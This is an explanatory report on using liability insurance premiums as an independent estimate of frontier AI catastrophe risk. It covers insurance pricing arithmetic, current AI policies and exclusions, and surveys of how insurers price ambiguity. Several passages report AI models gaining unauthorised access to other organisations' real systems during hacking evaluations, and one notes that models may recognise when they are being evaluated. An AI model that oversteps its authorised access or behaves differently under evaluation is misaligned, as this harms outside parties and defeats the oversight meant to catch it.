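# Insurance Premiums as an Independent Estimate of Frontier AI Risk

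## What would make an insurance premium a second estimate of AI risk?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, and many researchers and legislators, think such a model could one day cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks on a large scale. Nobody has a well-tested figure for how likely that is. The most detailed public assessments come from the developers, who know their models best but also make money by selling them.

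A few legal scholars and insurance specialists have proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, which pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed. An insurer would have to set a price, called the premium, for taking on those damages. A more likely catastrophe should mean a higher premium, so in principle the premium could provide another estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Most of the proposal's supporters want insurance mainly because it might make developers more careful. The estimate would be a by-product, but a valuable one, because insurers would lose money if they got it wrong.

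### How developers state the risk now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low". In February, Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". It raised its rating from "very low" to "low" three weeks before the Opus 5.5 release, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. During such evaluations, four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

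The words "very low" and "low" show the direction of the change but not its size. "Low" could be twice "very low" or a hundred times higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the longer August document behind these ratings, builds its argument from similar claims. It calls severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", and calls the company "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it.

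Outsiders mostly reply in the same terms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk is low, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on the models that Anthropic released in November, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that the misalignment risk is still "low", but complains that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel. He would like to know what test score would have changed the decision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) criticizes an earlier "very low" more sharply, arguing that the reassurance went further than the evidence, partly because a model may notice when it is being evaluated.

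No American law yet requires AI developers to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set numerical thresholds only for the severity of harm. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). A committee analysis for the California Assembly explains that SB 53 prescribes no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess such risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that "risk assessment" in those rules means identifying a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Federal proposals have not gone further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have developers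 publish safety frameworks and submit to licensed verifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing proof of "reasonable" precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes to fill the gap with limits on expected harm, meaning the harm in each scenario weighted by its probability. Insurers already use a narrower version, counting only the harm they would have to pay for.

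### Why ask an insurer

To avoid relying on developers to assess themselves, the FRONTIER Act would have private auditors, called independent verification organisations, check their risk management and report to federal officials. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this creates the wrong incentives. He points out that developers would typically choose and pay their verifier, as securities issuers chose and paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, so verifiers would have a reason to grade leniently to keep their customers.

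An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses clients if it charges too much. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. They needed honest reports on electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the buyer of a faulty kettle is usually the person it would hurt. Much of the harm from a frontier model, however, would fall on people other than the buyer.

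Cristian Trout makes the most detailed case. He is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he argues that insurers do well with catastrophic risks they have recognised, even poorly measured ones, but badly with risks they never thought of. He did the research before joining the company, though it stands to gain from his conclusion. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he cites insurers' estimates of reactor-accident risk from the 1970s, which he considers better than the government's. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, also expect insurance to reward better measurement of risk. The best-known doubters are Daniel Schwarcz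 and Josephine Wolff. In a passage Trout quotes, they say they think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in ways that lead firms to reduce them.

Even supporters such as Weil and Arnold concede that nobody can feasibly measure AI risk beforehand, which is their reason for rejecting a tax on it. That is a problem for premiums, which also measure risk beforehand. Weil's later essay partly answers this by arguing that an insurer does not need the exact probability of a catastrophe, only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and that it can set a high price where evidence is thin. That may be enough to sell a policy, but a probability is then harder to infer from the price, because a high premium could reflect either the insurer's caution or a dangerous client.

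A client can leave an overpriced insurer at the next renewal, but an insurer that underprices a once-in-a-century disaster may profit for decades before anyone finds out. The client can also leave only if there is a rival, and the mandate Trout favours would probably produce a single specialised insurer.

### A small policy, taken apart

Insurance terms are easiest to learn from an ordinary example, here with invented figures. A small company that sells appointment software to clinics pays a premium of $14,000 for a year of liability cover. In return, the insurer will pay the damages the company owes for faulty software, up to a limit of $1 million.

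To arrive at $14,000 the insurer has to guess at the claims. Say it sees a 1-in-50 chance of a $100,000 claim during the year and a 1-in-200 chance of one that uses up the whole limit. Each possible payout times its probability, added together, gives the expected loss:

$100,000 × 1/50 + $1,000,000 × 1/200 = $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000

The other $7,000 is the loading, which pays for staff and expenses, the capital the insurer must keep in reserve, the possibility that the guesses are wrong, and profit. A loading of half the premium is not unusual, since Trout puts insurers' typical target for claims at 40 to 60 per cent of premiums. The premium in the example is 1.4 per cent of the limit, within the 0.3 to 3 per cent that he gives as typical for technology companies' errors-and-omissions policies, which cover this kind of mistake.

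The insurer estimated that the company had a 0.5 per cent chance of a million-dollar loss, but someone who saw only the premium and the limit might divide one by the other and conclude that the chance was 1.4 per cent.

An insurer that does not want to cover the full $1 million itself can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It might pay a reinsurer $6,500 to cover the part of any claim above $250,000. A second firm then has to judge the same risk. Policies also have exclusions, which are kinds of loss they don't cover. Trout considers it all but certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and many AI catastrophes would fall under one of these. The insurer calculates its expected loss only on what the policy covers, so a dangerous company can have a cheap policy.

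### Harm that nobody has to pay for

A liability policy pays only when the insured owes damages. If a model causes harm but no court would hold its developer liable, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to charge for that risk. Weil and Arnold's main argument against relying on insurance alone is that when gaps in the law, safe harbours or weak enforcement shield a company from liability, its premium no longer reflects its risk, even if a statute requires it to buy the policy.

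American law on AI liability is unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes liability exemptions for AI companies (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026), and the administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for dividing blame between the company that built a model and the one that deployed it. Premiums set under these conditions would partly reflect insurers' forecasts of litigation. An insurer can also cut its losses by hiring better lawyers, which could lower premiums without making the model safer. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators' findings from the insured company to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

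A developer may also have little reason to buy liability insurance when the damages could exceed everything it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $20 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. An insurer would need to charge more than $20 million a year to cover the full sum, at least four times what the cover is worth to the developer. A smaller policy would not help, since with $5 billion of insurance the developer would still owe $15 billion and go bankrupt. Judged by its own interests alone, the developer should buy no insurance against that event, so unless the law requires it to, there may be no premium to use as an estimate of the risk.

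How many frontier developers are in this position depends on the size of the bill. In 2025 Trout used $20 billion as the most that any company can insure commercially, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a bill that large but smaller AI companies probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic was the start-up most likely to raise the money. According to Infobae, Anthropic has since reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the size of bill it could absorb has presumably risen. Trout thinks the race for market share and young companies' overconfidence about rare disasters are better reasons to make insurance compulsory.

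Developers are not refusing all insurance. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim fits the arithmetic, because cover on that scale would protect a company against bills it could otherwise only just survive.

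### Four tests

A premium is a second estimate only if the insurer has its own knowledge of the risk. If underwriters (the insurer's staff who judge and price risks) read the developer's system card and add a margin, the premium is just the developer's estimate plus that margin. Weil expects underwriters to use a model's training compute, its capability and safety evaluations and the breadth of its deployment, and to draw on outside evaluators. Trout acknowledges that nearly all the relevant expertise sits inside the AI industry, and *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, calls sophisticated risk modelling for frontier systems a missing component. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) recommends an insurer owned jointly by the developers. Such an insurer would have better access to that expertise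 but would be less independent of the developers.

The insurer must also bear enough of the loss. An insurer whose liability is capped at $2 billion pays the same amount whether the catastrophe costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has little financial reason to work out which is more likely. Weil accepts this. He thinks the premium is a reliable signal only where the insurer's capital is at risk, and that the most extreme events would hardly affect the premium. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* (2026).

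An outsider also has to separate the risk from everything else in the price. Loading made up half of the clinic-software company's premium, even though the insurer knew that business well. Trout expects insurers willing to quote for frontier AI to ask, in some cases, for more than 10 per cent of the limit, which would not imply a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Weil wants insurers to charge extra for uncertainty because it would push developers to make their systems easier to evaluate. Outsiders would have to estimate that charge and subtract it to recover the probability of disaster.

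Finally, the policy has to cover the harms that matter. Exclusions and gaps in liability narrow what the premium measures, and no policy can cover some outcomes. Trout calls literally existential risks commercially uninsurable, and Weil adds disasters that would leave the courts unable to function. Both believe that precautions against the insurable harms would also reduce the uninsurable ones, because tighter containment and monitoring help against both. This is a reason to expect the two risks to rise and fall together, but it doesn't establish the ratio between them, so we can't work out the probability of the larger harms from a premium for the smaller ones.

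## What AI liability insurance can be bought today?

At the end of 2026, the only actual prices for AI liability insurance come from a voluntary market that mostly serves companies that use AI rather than the frontier developers that build it.

### What the developers have

The best-known figure dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That was still the most concrete evidence about any frontier developer in CSIS's 2026 survey of the market, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Developers already face much larger bills, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises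 the Financial Times report, insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, and OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance funded from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors.

Both companies have also reportedly looked at setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks. Because the parent company owns the captive, the premium is just the developer's own estimate of its risk. An outsider prices the risk only if the captive buys reinsurance, and then only the part that the reinsurer takes.

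Insurers also sell specialty policies to the major AI companies to reassure regulators and investors, Hindustan Times reports. Even a small policy shows that an outside firm has looked at the risk and accepted some of it. But a developer that buys a policy mainly for reassurance may choose a low limit and pay more than the cover is worth, which would make the premium a poor guide to its risk. Neither these reports nor those on OpenAI's $300 million state the premium.

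In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic doubts that the whole industry could cover a catastrophe. It also calls the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as National Law Review reports. The company says its existing policies may fall short if people misuse its models, if the models themselves cause harm, or if customers deploy them in high-risk settings. In its summary of risks, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it warns that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". None of the passages quoted in the press includes a limit, a premium or the name of an insurer.

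Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. A quote that Anthropic had turned down as too expensive would be better evidence of the market's limits. Still, insurance brokers agree with the company. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models, mainly because one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once.

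OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It confidentially submitted its own registration statement to the regulator in June 2026, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's Russian report, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

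The "contractual protections" in Anthropic's warning help explain who buys the rest of the insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. CSIS found comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers, with an exception for intellectual-property claims. A bank whose AI system makes an expensive mistake can therefore recover little from the developer, and has a reason to insure itself. These terms don't limit claims by people who never signed them, so the developer would still bear its largest possible liabilities, which are to the victims of a catastrophe.

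### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the client agree on a target for a particular AI system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays when the system misses it. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the policy covers up to $50 million. One of the insured systems screens mortgage applications, and Munich Re did its own evaluation of the tool.

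An insurer can price this kind of policy because it can test the tool on past cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mortgage tool gets 2 per cent of 10,000 old applications wrong, and the policy pays if the error rate passes 3 per cent next year. In a sample that large, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.14 percentage points, from the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000. A tool with a true error rate of 3 per cent would therefore be very unlikely to score 2 per cent by luck. The insurer mostly has to judge whether next year's applicants will resemble the old ones, and it will find out within a year. It cannot test a frontier model's risk of catastrophe this way, because there is no large record of past catastrophes to test it on.

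Newer sellers cover a wider range of losses. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that writes policies for insurers that supply the capital. Its backers, Chaucer and Axis Capital, operate in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla sells each client up to $25 million of cover for underperforming models, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, also has backing from Lloyd's and offers up to $50 million per client. CSIS names the AI voice software company ElevenLabs as one of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policyholders.

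Testudo launched its product in January 2026, in partnership with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. It sells to medium and large companies that use generative AI. Its policy covers litigation on a claims-made basis, so coverage depends on when someone makes the claim rather than when the AI made the mistake. This lets the insurer learn sooner whether its price was right.

On 1 January 2027, the cyber insurer Cowbell will start selling a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The policy pays after a defined "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output. According to a National Law Review article on the launch, it can cover the client's own costs, including misdirected payments and runaway bills for AI usage, as well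 as other people's claims for discrimination, bodily injury or property damage. An agent that ignored its permissions and broke into another company's systems might well qualify. But the small firm that deployed the agent would pay the premium, not the developer of the underlying model.

Underwriters of AI policies often simulate how a system will be used and count its errors, Hindustan Times reports. The results apply only to the system they tested. Some policies also cover only the models listed in the contract, and only while the client uses them for the stated purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which advises policyholders. Some insurers refuse to cover "black-box" systems, whose workings the client cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so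 an insurer could try to apply a black-box exclusion to almost any frontier model. AXA XL, which added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

None of these accounts includes a premium for any of the products. Trout's range for technology companies' errors-and-omissions cover, 0.3 to 3 per cent of the limit, would put a $50 million policy at between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year, but an AI policy could easily cost more. In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries said they would pay at least 10 per cent extra to have generative AI explicitly covered. For the clinic-software company with the $14,000 premium, that would add at least $1,400. But respondents don't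 have to pay what they say they would, and their answers reflect how worried buyers are, not what an insurer thinks the risk is.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most of the AI losses that insurers would pay for today fall under ordinary business policies. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent cover, where the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that put a similar share of insurers' exposure to AI agents in unpriced silent cover. Aon advises clients on such gaps and the start-up sells policies to fill them, so both gain if the figure alarms people. But Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, also wrote in February that insurers selling general liability cover, which pays for common injuries and damage to other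 people, "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Premiums for silent cover include no identifiable charge for AI, so nobody can use them to estimate the probability of AI losses.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broad one, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The other two are CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, which applies to separate policies for harm from a company's products and finished work. A National Law Review article warns that "arising out of" is broad enough to cover injuries that AI only partly caused. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for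 some specialty policies. It applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough for Berkley to refuse a claim.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, or about 48 per state, according to Bloomberg Law. The total probably reflects a few dozen insurance groups filing similar forms across the country, since CSIS counts just over 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April, The Information reported. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG said that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and had no plans to use the generative AI exclusion, and Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far.

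A chart that the Geneva Association adapted from Aon's work sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes the gaps in cover look worse than they are, because a company needs only one policy for each risk, and even a fully insured company could find most of the combinations excluded. It is more worrying that some of the risks have no cover under any of the eight.

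Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. In an October letter to leading insurers, Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, called them a "backward step" that would increase disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents buyers, who would rather keep silent cover for AI losses than pay for separate cover. RAND, a think tank, expects disputes even under existing policies, because AI losses don't fit neatly into the usual insurance categories. Its 2026 report describes a "mismatch" between companies' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market.

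Exclusions may be bad for businesses that need cover, but they would make AI premiums easier to observe. A company that loses its silent cover has to go without or buy a separate AI policy, which has its own premium. Cyber insurance developed this way over about twenty years.

### After the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability with safeguards off. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If insurers watched frontier models closely, these incidents should have affected the market.

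CSIS describes no insurance claim from any of them and no change in premiums. The one reaction it reports is that Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents, but Verisk confirmed this on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI's disclosure. Verisk was still considering the exclusions in October.

One reason for the lack of claims is that the break-ins did little damage. Hugging Face did ask OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the wider AI community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. That request was not a lawsuit, but a court award of the same size would be twice the largest limit any specialist AI insurer offers and a third of OpenAI's reported cover. Insurers might also dispute whether they had to pay. After the break-ins, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs urged companies to check how their policies define "user". If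 the word means an employee or contractor, damage by a rogue agent may not be covered.

Insurers may also not have had time to raise prices. Most business policies run for a year, so an insurer that became worried in August would have to wait until the next renewal to charge a client more, in some cases until the summer of 2027. William Altman of CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, gives a reason to expect increases. He argues that ransomware gangs used to need a paid team, and the cost limited how many victims were worth attacking. If agents can do the work cheaply, many small businesses become worthwhile targets and their cyber premiums should go up. Those increases would be some evidence of the risk from criminals using AI, but very little evidence of which developer's model was the most dangerous.

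### What these premiums measure

Even a full list of prices would mostly show how often AI products make mistakes that lead to claims. To see why, suppose a frontier developer buys a $50 million policy that covers anything it might owe, up to the limit. These figures are invented too. The insurer sees a 1-in-50 chance of a $10 million claim for ordinary errors and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that uses up the whole limit. Its expected loss is:

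$10,000,000 × 1/50 + $50,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $200,000 + $5,000 = $205,000

If the loading is half the premium, the policy costs $410,000. If the insurer thought the catastrophe was ten times as likely, the second term would rise to $50,000 and the premium to $500,000, an increase of 22 per cent. The premium would rise by about the same amount if the insurer instead raised only its estimate of the chance of an ordinary claim, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 41. An outsider who saw only the new price could not tell which estimate had changed.

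The problem is the low limit, which makes any catastrophe count as a $50 million loss. A policy that paid only for losses above $1 billion would be much more informative, because few ordinary errors cost that much and most of the expected loss would come from disasters. CSIS's survey does not describe any of the specialist AI insurers it covers as selling such a policy.

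## How is a premium turned into a probability?

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few large ones might cover frontier developers against a narrow set of catastrophic AI risks for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, provided the limit was no more than a few hundred million dollars. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. No developer is known to have paid a premium in Trout's range, so it is only a rough estimate of what insurers might charge, but it is enough for a worked example.

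Suppose a developer pays $8 million a year for $100 million of this cover. To find out how likely the insurer thinks a catastrophe is, an outsider has to work backwards from that price through the insurer's calculations.

### What goes into the price

In simplified form, the arithmetic is:

premium = (expected loss + cost of capital + allowance for uncertainty − investment income) ÷ (1 − expense share)

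An actuary estimates the expected loss from past data or a model. An insurer that promises to pay $100 million also needs money in reserve in case it has to pay. Shareholders put up that money and want a return for risking it, which is the cost of capital. Regulators and rating agencies influence how much the insurer must hold. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) noted that American regulators might look harder at an insurer whose premiums were more than three times its surplus, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes.

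The allowance for uncertainty is the extra an insurer charges because its estimate of the risk may be wrong. The actuary recommends a price to the underwriter, who may add a margin without realising that the actuary already has, and the reinsurer's price may include another. Three compounded margins of 25 per cent would nearly double the price. One actuary surveyed for the 1993 paper priced a 35 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss. The actuary charged exactly the expected loss, $35,000, when experts agreed on the chance, but multiplied it by 1.25 when they disagreed, charging $43,750 and writing "Conf factor" in the notes.

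The expense share covers commissions, staff and taxes. Insurers count it as a fraction of the premium, so the equation divides by the fraction that remains. If expenses take 30 per cent, 70 cents of each premium dollar is left. Another actuary, pricing a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000, multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. Kunreuther and colleagues read that as an adjustment for a doubtful probability, but an insurer with 30 per cent expenses would do the same. Even with the actuary's notes, it is hard to tell whether the increase covers expenses or is a margin for uncertainty.

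An insurer earns investment income because it collects the premium now and pays claims later. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked out the probabilities implied by nuclear insurance premiums for the American nuclear regulator. For liability cover, they assumed about two and a half years between the premium and the payment of a large claim. At 1980 interest rates of about 11.5 per cent, a dollar of premium would grow to $1.31 in that time.

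They also found a simpler way to write the equation. They multiplied the expected loss by a single number, A, which stands for everything in the price except expected loss and expenses. A is above 1 if the insurer adds margins and below 1 if investment income outweighs them. If every claim uses up the whole limit, the expected loss is just the probability times the limit, and the equation turns round to give:

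implied probability = premium × (1 − expense share) ÷ (limit × A)

### One price, many probabilities

The premium and the limit are known in the example, and expenses of 30 per cent are a reasonable assumption. That leaves A. The standard economic model, which *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* takes as its starting point, assumes that an insurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. If competition also drives that profit to zero and we ignore interest, A is 1:

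$8,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ $100,000,000 = 5.6 per cent a year

Now suppose the insurer will take the risk only if the premium, after expenses, is four times the expected loss. Then A is 4 and the implied probability is 1.4 per cent. In the longer equation, the $5.6 million left after expenses might consist of $1.4 million of expected loss, $3 million for capital and $1.2 million for uncertainty.

Both figures are the chance of a paid claim. Not every catastrophe would lead to one, because of exclusions and gaps in liability. If only half did, a 1.4 per cent chance of a claim would mean a 2.8 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

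The same $8 million premium is therefore consistent with many different beliefs about the risk. The table gives the yearly chance of a catastrophe for several combinations, assuming expenses of 30 per cent and that every claim uses up the limit.

| Price after expenses | Every catastrophe leads to a claim | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to expected loss | 5.6% | 11.2% | 56% |
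| 2 times expected loss | 2.8% | 5.6% | 28% |
| 4 times expected loss | 1.4% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10 times expected loss | 0.56% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The figure of 5.6 per cent appears for three insurers, one that adds no markup and covers everything, one that adds a large markup and covers half, and one that adds an even larger markup and covers very little. We cannot tell from the price alone which case is right, because the equation has at least two unknowns.

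Other assumptions matter too, though less. Some claims would be for less than the full $100 million. If these made up a quarter of the expected loss, the risk-neutral chance of a full payout would fall from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent, while the chance of a claim of any size would rise. The assumed expense share can also include profit. Chernick and colleagues used 30 per cent for the commercial nuclear insurers, but reported that actual expenses on property cover averaged 16.5 per cent of premiums between 1957 and 1979. Using 16.5 per cent would raise the risk-neutral chance of a full payout in the example from 5.6 to 6.7 per cent.

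The premium does put a ceiling on the insurer's estimate of the chance of a full payout. Even an insurer with no expenses, earning 1980 interest rates, would lose money on average if that chance were above about 10.5 per cent. So unless the insurer is deliberately selling at a loss, it must think the chance is lower. The ceiling applies only to payouts, not to catastrophes the policy would not cover.

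The premium does not set an equally firm lower limit on the probability. If the insurer kept the whole $100 million in reserve and its shareholders wanted 5.6 per cent a year on it above the return on safe investments, the cost of capital would use up the entire $5.6 million. The premium would then be $8 million even if the insurer thought a catastrophe almost impossible. Insurers normally spread the same capital over many risks, so this is an extreme case, but the rarer the event, the larger the share of the premium that is likely to pay for capital.

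### How much do insurers add when they are unsure?

Some evidence about the size of A comes from asking insurance professionals to price imaginary risks. The aim was to test whether the professionals were averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. For example, a bet on a fair coin is only risky, but a bet on a coin that somebody may have bent is also ambiguous, because the chance of heads is unknown.

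Kunreuther and colleagues reported three surveys. In the first, Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, and received 463 valid replies. One scenario concerned a manufacturer's warranty on 100,000 personal computers, each of which might need a $100 repair. With a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown, the expected loss was $1 per computer. When the breakdowns were independent, the median actuary charged about $1.05 if the probability was well established and $2 if it was ambiguous. When the breakdowns were perfectly correlated, so that either every computer failed or none did, the median prices rose to $1.22 and about $11.

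The correlated version more closely resembles a frontier AI catastrophe, where a single event would cause an enormous loss. In that version, the median price was eleven times the expected loss. The multiple was ten when the chance of a breakdown was 0.1 per cent, but only two and a half when it was 10 per cent, so ambiguity seems to raise the price of rare events by the largest proportion. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Six others, all of whom had received questionnaires with ambiguous probabilities, refused to insure the risks.

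The underwriter survey went to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and 43 of them returned 171 questionnaires. The underwriters priced a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions the probability was ambiguous, with "wide disagreement" among experts about it. In others the loss could be anywhere from nothing to $2 million. The instructions were to leave expenses, profit and investment return out of the premium.

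For a leaking underground tank of toxic chemicals, their average price was $17,500 when the probability and loss were both known, $24,400 when only the loss was uncertain, and $27,000 when only the probability was ambiguous. With an ambiguous probability and an uncertain loss, it was $32,300, or 3.2 times the expected loss. The corresponding multiples were 2.9 for an earthquake and 2.7 for an unnamed risk. A multiple of four for frontier AI therefore looks reasonable and perhaps a little low, because AI experts disagree about much more than the probability of a loss.

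Oddly, the underwriters charged 1.75 times the expected loss even when they knew the probability and size of the loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored the instructions and considered the other risks on their company's books. If so, part of the multiple is a cost of capital.

The reinsurance survey drew only 123 valid replies from 1,390 questionnaires. Respondents priced a 0.5 per cent chance of loss. For a defective product, their average price rose from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the expected loss when both the probability and the size of the loss became uncertain. But for an unnamed risk with a known probability, they charged slightly less than the expected loss, so insurers do not always add a margin.

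Because so few reinsurers had replied, the researchers also interviewed some. Reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, at a higher price. But if they suspected they had not been told something important, they would tend to refuse at any price. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than an insurer does, so refusal is a real possibility, and it would leave no premium to interpret.

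### When experts give a range or disagree

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, gave insurers more definite information. They asked 80 people at American insurance companies, mostly actuaries, to imagine insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probability of such damage. In some cases both firms estimated 1 per cent, in some both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, and in others one firm estimated 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent.

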